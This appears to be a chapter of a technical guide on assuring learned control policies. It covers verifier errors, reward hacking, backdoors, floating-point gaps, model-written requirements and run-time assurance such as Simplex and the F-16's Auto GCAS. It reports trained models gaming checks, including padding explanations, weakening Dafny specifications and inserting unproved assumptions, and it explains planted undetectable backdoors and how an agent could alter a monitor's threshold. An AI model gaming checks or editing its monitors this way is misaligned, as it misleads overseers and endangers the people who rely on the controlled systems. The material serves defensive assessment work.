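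In one experiment, a model was trained with an incomplete check, which tested whether the features named in its explanation were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features where three were enough. On rules it had never trained on, the final model scored 0.940 on the incomplete check, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The damage recurred in all ten repeat runs and was clear in seven, but its size varied a lot. Some imperfect checks did no harm, mainly those that still ranked better answers above worse ones.

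A developer who looked only at the 0.940 would have thought the training had succeeded. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives mathematical limits on how well verifier errors can be detected from the verifier's feedback alone. The developer therefore needs a second source of evidence about whether the answers are right.

Similar problems occur even with formal verifiers. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write specifications for existing code, rewarding it when the verifier built into the programming language Dafny could prove that the code met them. The model learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs for given specifications. The verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs exploited weak specifications instead of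 solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications, a revised training method raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, list what a model can do to a specification if it is able to edit it. It can weaken what the program guarantees, exclude the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. They add an audit that overrides the verifier, and set the rewards so that none of this is worthwhile:

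| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

On held-out tasks based on real software projects, the share that the model could verify rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to change the project's actual code, the share that passed the project's withheld tests rose only from 59.6% to 72.5%. The benchmark's proofs are about a separate model of the code, so a perfect proof rate doesn't guarantee that the real change works.

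### Where the pressure goes

Optimising against a set of tests can produce an unsafe policy that passes them. If an unsafe policy passes the tests 5% of the time, 100 attempts will probably produce one that passes. A sound check, given its stated assumptions, never passes a policy that violates the property checked, however many attempts are made. The models trained with Dafny found programs that satisfied what it checked but not what people wanted, and they did this without making it prove anything false.

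The generator can still exploit whatever the checked property omits. Suppose the generator for the tank gets more reward for a fuller tank, and a sound check ensures that the level never exceeds 9 m. The generator can no longer gain anything by raising the valve's closing threshold above 8.4 m, but it can produce a policy that reopens the valve every time the level drops slightly below 8.4 m. The valve may then move every few seconds instead of a few times a day. The policy still passes because the property doesn't limit valve movements. After a few months, the worn valve may need 3 seconds to close instead of the 2 seconds assumed in the proof, which then no longer applies to the tank.

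If a requirement omits a limit, strong optimisation will tend to produce policies that exceed that limit whenever doing so improves the reward, whereas with an unbiased generator the omission causes harm only if a policy happens to exceed it. An assessor who relies on a sound check should therefore ask what the generator was rewarded for and which unstated limits a policy could exceed to increase that reward.

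### Checking the tests before training

A team can look for these gaps before the generator can exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker, which means feeding it many unusual or wrong answers to see which ones it accepts. One defect the paper describes is accepting a program's printed output as evidence that the program is correct.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured in advance how often each check ranked the worse of two explanations higher, using pairs whose true scores they knew. The check that later led to padding did so in about 21% of pairs, and a check based only on the final decision did so in 50%, no better than chance. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of damage training would do, though not how much. A team testing a control policy can try its tests on deliberately bad policies, as it would with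 a formal check. For example, the tank's whole-metre tests would pass a policy that closes at 8.6 m.

### Held-out tests

Durand and colleagues propose that an internal certification team, or engineers acting for the authority, withhold part of every batch of flight data from the developers. The developers hand over a finished model, and the certification team runs it on the withheld data. If the model fails, the developers may learn what kinds of conditions cause trouble but may not retrain on the failed examples.

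Held-out tests catch a policy that has adapted to particular inputs, like the whole-metre levels, but not one that exploits the scoring rule. The padded explanations scored 0.940 on rules the model had never seen, because the check didn't detect padding there either. The held-out tests therefore need their own scoring method, preferably one based on the hazard itself, such as measuring whether water left the tank.

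A generator can also adapt to a test it never sees if the result affects its reward. Ma and colleagues score a model partly on *hidden probes*, intermediate facts from a reference proof that the model is not shown. This is a sensible way to train, but an assessor can use a test as independent evidence only if its results have influenced neither the training nor the choice of the policy.

### Limiting the number of submissions

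Each time developers submit a policy and receive a result, they learn something about the held-out tests. The assessor can allow for this by demanding more tests. Suppose the assessor accepts up to k submissions and wants at most a 5% chance that a policy failing 1% of its runs gets through. Then each such policy may pass with a probability of at most 0.05/k:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05/k

One submission needs about 300 tests, and 100 submissions need only about 760. These numbers hold even if the assessor uses the same secret tests every time, as long as the developers hear only "pass" or "fail". Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the developers learn nothing about the individual tests that they could use to design the next candidate.

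The calculation no longer works if the assessor reveals which tests failed. The developers can then repair exactly those cases, and after enough rounds a policy can pass all 760 tests while failing 1% of its runs in service. But developers can't improve a policy efficiently without details. A practical compromise is to release the failed cases, retire those tests, and draw new ones for the next submission. Running new tests on a real aircraft is expensive, which is a good reason to limit the number of submissions.

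The developers can still try as many candidates as they like on their own tests without weakening the final result, because they don't use the secret tests to choose a candidate.

### Testing in service conditions

A policy can respond only to its inputs. If the inputs during testing come from the same distribution as those in service, the policy can't tell the two apart, and the bound of 3/n applies to both. Volkswagen's software could recognize the official test because it differed from normal driving in ways the car could sense. An assessor can reduce such differences by choosing test conditions at random and keeping them secret, and by testing on the real machine with its normal sensors. The team can also remove inputs that the policy doesn't need. For example, a tank controller without access to a clock or the date can't use either to identify the day of an inspection.

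Tests usually approach service conditions in stages. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe such a sequence for a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. They first ran the controller design with a simulated aircraft, then replaced the design with C code generated from it. They next connected this code to a real-time simulation, then to the sensors and actuators of the real aircraft on the ground, and finally flew it. A failure that first appears at one stage may come from something the previous stage left out. However, because this controller keeps learning in flight, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

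The tests covered 11 of the team's 15 requirements. The four left out include turbulence and engine failure, although the controller's purpose was to cope with unexpected faults. As a milder substitute, the team changed how the aircraft flies by lowering the flaps and landing gear. Most test pilots would refuse to fly 300 tests with real engine failures, so most of the evidence about the most dangerous conditions has to come from simulation, where a learned policy is most likely to have adapted to something that real flight lacks.

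## Faults and hidden behaviour that formal verification misses

A proof covers every input in a region, including conditions too dangerous to test in flight. But it applies to a mathematical description of the policy, while the deployed system runs a compiled program on a particular processor. The proof also depends on the tool that found it and the requirement it was given. A fault in any of these can leave a verified policy unsafe, and the choice of generator affects how likely such faults are.

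### Inputs outside the region checked

Suppose training had produced this network for the water tank:

y = 1 − ReLU(x − 7) + 1.5 × ReLU(x − 8.8)

Between 8.4 and 9 m, y is at most −0.4, so a verifier can prove that the network always closes the valve in that range. If the level sensor fails and reports its maximum of 12 m, y is 0.8, so the network opens the valve and the tank overflows. This behaviour is unintended. The simulator never produced a reading above 9 m, so the network was never trained to respond sensibly to one.

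The proof assumed that every reading would lie in the region checked. An assessor can spot the problem by comparing that region with everything the sensor can report, including its fault values. The team can then try to extend the proof to the full range, which here immediately gives a counterexample. Or it can put a few lines of conventional code in front of the network to order the valve closed whenever a reading falls outside the checked region.

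A dishonest trainer could also plant such behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a trainer can supply a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Anyone with a secret key can then change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

The theorem assumes that the examiner's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that certain problems used in cryptography are hard. The attacker must also be able to alter the inputs. For models in general, the result covers examiners who can only query the model. For examiners who can also read the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer.

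These faults do not make a valid proof wrong. If a small change to the input can flip a network's answer, a sound verifier cannot prove that no small change will. It will either find a counterexample or, more likely, run out of time, so a timeout may be the only sign of the fault that an assessor sees.

The theorem implies that a fast verifier must usually fail to prove this kind of stability, even for honestly trained networks of those two kinds. If it usually succeeded on them, its failure on dishonestly trained ones would expose those networks, which the theorem rules out. But the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, so the theorem implies little about controllers as small as the ACAS Xu networks.

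The team is still free to prove other properties. If a verifier proves that a tank network closes the valve at every reading from 8.4 to 12 m, then no secret key can make it open the valve in that range. If the team can't get such a proof, the remedies are weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training may not remove the hidden behaviour. Averaging the network's answers over slightly randomised inputs can suppress it, but only if the team knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

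### Arithmetic that differs from the proof

Most neural-network verifiers analyse a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but the deployed network usually rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be wrong about the deployed one.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, so a larger x should never give a smaller result. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives about 0.93749994. A correct proof that the formula's output never falls as the input rises would therefore not hold for the program.

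The order of operations can also change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to *TAO* (2025), a deployed network's output can vary from run to run because the software may add numbers in a different order, merge operations or schedule them differently. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that differences can also arise because the verifier usually reads a converted copy of the trained network, and each conversion can slightly change what the network computes. To address this, it uses one shared representation for both running and checking the network.

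Rounding can invalidate the proof only if the error exceeds the proof's margin. For the original tank network, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes y by less than a millionth, and the proved maximum is −0.2, so the proof easily holds. In a large network the errors accumulate, so the team needs to calculate a bound on them.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, derives one for networks that choose the option with the highest score. Let m be the lead of the winning score over another score at some input, and let L be the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, the choice stays the same for all changes up to size ε if the first condition below holds for every other option. With rounding, the second must hold:

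m > L × ε

m > L × ε + D

Here D is an upper bound on the combined effect of rounding at the original input and at any other input within ε. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, except when the result is extremely small, which needs a separate allowance. The analysis adds up these errors layer by layer, accounting for how later weights can magnify earlier errors. It also has to show that no number grows too large for the format. Murray accounts for rounding in the check itself too. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, but the Python program that runs the check is separate and unverified.

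Murray's experiments show why the generator matters. He searched for images that a checker assuming exact arithmetic had certified as stable, but whose classification a small change could alter in the network as actually run. He found none for three normally trained networks at the usual sizes of change. For networks whose weights an adversary had chosen, he found such failures in 0.25% to 7.9% of the certified images, although these networks were almost as accurate as before and the checker could not distinguish them from the normally trained ones.

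An assessor can look for faults by running the same inputs through the verifier's version of the network and the real controller. If their outputs differ by more than the calculated bound, either the two are not the same network or the bound is wrong.

A better remedy would be to verify the code that actually runs, but current tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight C program verifiers on 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even successful verification would cover only the C source, so the team would still have to check the compiler's output.

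For a very small network, a computer can check the compiled program by trying every input. There are about 630,000 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8.4 and 9, so the team can run the tank network on all of them in about a second on the real processor. This also catches compiler errors. A second input with as many values would give about 400 billion combinations, and five inputs would make the method impractical.

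Another option is a *quantised* network that works in integers, which *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends to avoid floating-point problems. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows, so the team has to check for overflow, as with the averaged sensor readings earlier.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program built for speed, and it can be wrong. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported that every property in a vision transformer benchmark held. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on. No other tool had found a counterexample, so the competition results did not contradict Marabou's.

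The paper's benchmark of hidden violations exposed bugs in three leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, and later became part of the competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every question in the benchmark had a counterexample in the 2025 competition, so any tool that answered "holds" probably had a bug. An assessor can keep a similar private benchmark and run it before trusting a new version of a tool. Passing is only weak evidence that the tool is free of bugs, because a bug may affect kinds of network that the benchmark doesn't include.

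The stronger remedy is to make the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check. Take the claim that no level from 8.4 to 9 m makes y zero or more in the original tank network. Both neurons are active in this region. With a and b for their outputs, the network amounts to three equations:

a − x + 7 = 0

b − x + 8 = 0

y − 1 + a − 0.5b = 0

The proof consists of three numbers: −1, 0.5 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results:

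y + 0.5x − 4 = 0

If x is at least 8.4 and y is at least 0, the left side is at least 0.2, so the equation cannot be true and no such level exists. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the three numbers, because wrong ones would not produce a contradiction. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints, guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other.

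If some neurons are undecided, the verifier splits the problem into cases, and the proof becomes a tree with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker first confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property, then that each intermediate result follows from a permitted rule and that every branch ends in a contradiction. It must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

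If rounding errors caused a flaw in the verifier's proof, the check fails at one of the branches and the user gets a warning. The property may still be true, since a flawed proof can have a correct conclusion. Another solver can then try to prove that branch.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of cases, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The program that checks the proof also has to be independent of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou produces proofs but that its checker was part of Marabou, and argues for a simple external checker, ideally one that has been proved sound.

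Even a proved checker is sound only under the assumptions of its proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a verified program that certifies the stability of a network's answers. Murray refuted this certifier's results. The code meets its proven specification, but the proof applies to a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

### Policies that change after the check

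A policy with memory, unlike the policy considered so far, may give different commands for the same reading. Suppose a tank program closes the valve when the average of the last two readings is 8.4 m or more. An engineer who holds the level constant at 8.4 m will see the valve close correctly. But in a filling tank the previous reading is 20 cm lower, so the average reaches 8.4 m only when the current reading is 8.5 m. The level can then rise to almost 9.1 m.

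A proof that treats the command as a function of only the current reading doesn't apply to a policy that remembers earlier cycles. An assessor can detect memory by looking for variables that keep their values from one cycle to the next, or by giving the policy the same reading after different histories and checking whether the commands differ. The closed-loop proof can include the stored values as part of the state, but it then has to cover every value the memory can hold, including its contents after a restart.

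In reinforcement learning, a policy often picks its commands partly at random during training to try different actions. If the team verifies the most likely command but leaves the random choice switched on, the proof doesn't cover the policy that runs. At one reading per second, a policy that picks a wrong command once in a million readings does so about every 12 days. The simplest remedy is to remove the random choice before verification. If the policy needs it, the team can treat the random number as another input and prove the property for every value it can take. If the outputs vary because the order of calculations changes, the team can use numerical libraries that fix the order, but *TAO* warns that these reduce performance and take engineering effort.

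If the policy keeps learning in service, its weights soon differ from the verified ones. For a policy that should be static, the team can store the weights in read-only memory and have the controller compare their digital fingerprint with the approved one at every startup. The approved record also has to identify the compiler, numerical library and processor, because changing any of these can change the results.

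### One model writing the requirement, the program and the proof

A verified program needs a specification, an implementation and a proof, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, and a language model can write all three. A separate checker catches a bad proof, and the proof catches a program that violates the specification, but neither catches a bad specification.

Suppose a model accounts for the tank controller sampling once a second but not for the valve taking 2 seconds to close. It generates a requirement that the valve must start to close at 8.8 m, a program that meets this requirement, and a correct proof that it does. The level can still reach almost 9.4 m.

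*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) studies systems that write a specification from an English description and then write a program to match. Because the program depends on the specification, the researchers check the specification separately against a list of obligations hidden from the system. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) likewise distinguishes programs that merely pass the verifier from those whose specification also matches the request. It found that automatic repair produced more verified code only when the system could not delete the specification's requirements. An assessor should therefore check the requirement's history, and somebody has to justify any weakening that followed a failed proof. A number that nobody can derive from the hazard, such as the 8.8 m, is another warning sign.

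Having a second model write the requirement helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers have long gathered evidence on this question for human programmers.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

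About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer. Others forgot one of the two ways three points on a straight line can form an angle. The programs with common faults came from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain those faults. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said that using several programs could still be worthwhile.

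Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the standard explanation, due to Eckhardt and Lee, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs from the same source,

P(both fail) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

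Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of these, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1 input in a million, but they actually both fail on 1 in 10,000. Programs from different sources can fail together less often, even less often than if their failures were independent, when inputs that are hard for one source are easy for the other. Almeida and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced joint failures between human programmers.

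*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several vendors, writing in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was again geometrical. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Some other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

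When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But voting could not remove the failures that most of the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a control program most needs an independent check.

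Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. A smaller exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that models from two companies shared some errors that both made confidently.

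It is therefore useful to get a requirement from a second model, preferably from another company, but its agreement with the first is limited evidence that the requirement is correct. These studies measured programs and exam answers, not requirements for control systems, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more independent when they write requirements. DO-330's conditions for dissimilar tools reflect the same concern.

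The safer remedy is for people to derive the requirement from the hazard analysis before they see the program, and to prevent the generator from editing it. If a model has also written a requirement, a solver can search for situations in which the two differ. For the tank, it would find that at a reading of 8.5 m the valve must close under the engineers' requirement but may stay open under the model's. Someone would then have to investigate, and would find that the model's requirement omits the 2 seconds. If the engineers had forgotten them too, the solver would have found no difference, and the quickest way to notice the mistake would be to time the valve on the real tank.

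## Limiting the policy while it runs

Some policies enter service even though the team could not prove every property it wanted to. A planner that replans during a flight also issues commands that nobody has seen before. In both cases, engineers can add *run-time assurance*, a simpler system that monitors the controller and overrides it before the plant leaves a safe region. The team then has to verify the simpler system instead of the policy.

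### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the basic arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add or delete any, and a short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

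A control command is harder to judge, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is right. In Sha's solution, the system rejects any command that might take the plant outside the conditions a simple, verified controller can handle, and accepts every other command without proof that it is right. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the well-tried control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

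This *Simplex architecture* has four parts: an untrusted controller, a monitor, a verified backup and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

command sent = the controller's command, if the predicted next state is in S

command sent = the backup's command, otherwise

Here S is a set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

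For the water tank, the untrusted controller can be any neural network, and the backup simply closes the valve. S comes from the tank's safety certificate, which allows levels up to 8.6 m while the valve is open. Now suppose the level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m in either direction:

| Reading | Highest possible level | Level a second later with the valve open | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 m | 8.2 m | 8.4 m | lets the command through |
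| 8.29 m | 8.39 m | 8.59 m | lets the command through |
| 8.3 m | 8.4 m | 8.6 m, the edge of S | closes the valve |
| 8.4 m | 8.5 m | 8.7 m | closes the valve |

The monitor therefore has to force the valve closed at every reading of 8.3 m or more. When the sensor reads 0.1 m too high, the valve closes at a true level of only 8.2 m, so the plant loses some capacity.

This monitor is a single comparison that can be checked by hand. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after the developers retrain it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts this as a major benefit but argues that run-time assurance shouldn't replace all confidence in the main controller. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) accordingly combines checks before use with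 monitors in operation.

### What the team still has to verify

Sha lists three required properties: faults in the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts run on time, and the backup works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first two need particular care with learned controllers. A language-model agent with write access to the controller's files could change the 8.3 in the monitor to 8.8 while trying to fix something else. A large network that shares a processor with the monitor could delay it by a second, long enough for the tank to overflow.

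The main aviation standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, a commercial product without source code, or a human pilot. The standard adds an *input manager*, which checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup uses it.

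The harm that a failure of the untrusted controller could cause determines the assurance level of the trusted parts. The designer also has to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Finally, the designer has to calculate where the protection works:

protected region = (states where a monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (states where a backup can recover)

The standard allows use of the system only inside this region. It also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed controller.

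Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. The architecture provides this protection only inside the protected region and only against hazards the monitor measures.

### Shields and barrier-function filters

A Simplex switch hands control to the backup even when a small correction would have been enough. Other methods replace the policy's command with a better one.

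A *shield* checks each command from the policy and replaces any that isn't allowed. It suits systems with a limited number of states and commands. Before operation, a computer works out which commands are allowed in each state. A command is allowed if, whatever the plant does next, the system can still obey the safety rule forever. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In one example, a water tank, the shield prevents overflow and stops the valve from switching too often.

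Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use a shield during training so that a policy can explore without causing damage. But if the policy isn't penalized for triggering the shield, training gives it no incentive to stay away from the limit. Developers then have to install the shield along with the policy and expect it to intervene often.

A *barrier-function filter* suits commands that can take any value. It sends the command closest to the one the controller wanted, provided that the plant doesn't approach the limit too fast. Suppose the tank has a valve that can set the inflow u anywhere from 0 to 0.2 m/s without delay, and let h be the remaining distance to the limit, 9 minus the level. The filter solves this problem at each step:

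minimise (u − desired u)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The distance h shrinks at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α × (9 − level). With α at 0.1 per second, the filter allows these inflows:

| Level | Highest inflow |
|---|---|
| 7 m or less | 0.2 m/s, the valve's maximum |
| 8 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 8.5 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 8.9 m | 0.01 m/s |

The distance between the level and 9 m shrinks by at most a tenth each second, so the level never reaches 9 m. In simulations of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, Hobbs and colleagues found that the Simplex methods switched from full acceleration to full braking. The barrier filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more cautious.

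The filter works only if at least one command always satisfies the condition. With the original valve, which takes 2 seconds to close, no command can stop the water from rising during the next second. With this valve, the function h has to depend on the valve's position, as the tank's certificate does.

### Checking each new plan before following it

A planner that runs in operation produces a sequence of future commands, and a run-time checker can examine the whole sequence. Unlike a symbolic plan checker such as VAL, it has to predict the motion of the plant as well. It accepts a new plan only if two conditions hold:

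1. The next part of the plan stays within the limits, whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions.
2. From the end of that part, a known *fail-safe continuation* also stays within the limits and ends in a state where the system can safely remain.

A car can stay stopped, an aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that avoids nearby spacecraft. If the planner fails, or if the checker rejects its plan or runs out of time, the system follows the last continuation that passed the check.

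Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. An obstacle is 65 m ahead. The planner proposes another second at the same speed, which would leave 45 m. The checker accepts this because the car could still stop. A second later, the planner proposes the same again, which would leave only 25 m. The checker rejects the plan, and the car brakes and stops 5 m before the obstacle.

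Hobbs and colleagues point out that the continuation can also come from an untrusted source, even a neural network, because a monitor checks each proposal before the system relies on it. They also warn that predictions over longer periods are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested this approach for self-driving cars in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Their checker accounts for every movement that the traffic rules allow other road users to make. In critical situations recorded in real city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other traffic. The guarantee does not cover a driver who breaks the rules in a way the checker's model leaves out.

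### Safety trips and how often they act

Process plants have used a similar separation for decades. A process controller keeps the level, pressure or temperature where production needs it. A separate *safety trip*, with its own sensor, logic and valve, shuts the process down if the measurement goes too far. The trip doesn't examine the controller's commands, so engineers can replace the controller with a learned policy without changing the trip. But whether the trip is good enough depends on how often the new policy makes it act:

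accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand

Suppose the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. With one demand every ten years, the plant has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every thousand years. With ten demands a year, it has one accident every ten years, even though the trip is unchanged.

This calculation assumes that each demand has its own 1 in 100 chance of failure. A trip may instead get stuck and stay stuck until the next inspection. If it gets stuck about once in 50 years and engineers test it once a year, it will be stuck about 1% of the time. There can then be no more accidents than breakdowns, however frequent the demands, so the limit is about one accident in 50 years. This is why IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand only for functions with at most one demand a year. Either way, the plant is far less safe than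 it was with one demand in ten years.

A policy that someone has optimised for production can easily cause such an increase. Suppose the tank fills ten times a day and the trip acts at 8.3 m. Disturbances make the highest level in each fill vary around the policy's target, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If each demand has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failure, the results are:

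| Target level | Demands on the trip | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 m | one in about 9 years | one in about 865 years |
| 8.02 m | about 9 a year | one in about 11 years |
| 8.2 m | about 580 a year | about 6 a year |

The target rises by only 12 cm between the first two rows, but the accident rate rises about eighty-fold. Rewarding the generator for a fuller tank, with no penalty for trips, favors a higher target. The generator may learn to leave the valve open and let the trip end every fill, which would place 3,650 demands a year on the trip.

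An assessor should set a maximum demand rate for the policy, meaning how often it may trigger the safety system, and the team should count demands during trials. Penalising each trip in training helps, but the trained policy will still cause some trips if the extra production outweighs the penalty. A fixed upper limit on the policy's target, well below the trip point, is easier to check.

### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance on the F-16

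The F-16 fighter has one of the best-documented examples of run-time assurance, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

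In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find an acceptable limit, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The resulting rule allows an automatic recovery only when waiting another 1.5 seconds would be too late. In a 45-degree dive at 460 miles per hour, an aircraft loses about 700 feet in that time, so the system has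 to wait until the aircraft has less than that to spare.

Test flights ended in 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would imply a failure rate below about 0.2%. Hobbs and colleagues give a reliability of 98%, which presumably covers more than whether the manoeuvre works once it has started. By 2016, the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s, and it had saved four pilots. A later count, which Asia Times attributes to the Air Force Safety Center, is ten lives and nine aircraft saved.

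The F-35 has had the automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version continues. The U.S. Navy is about to start fitting the system to two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

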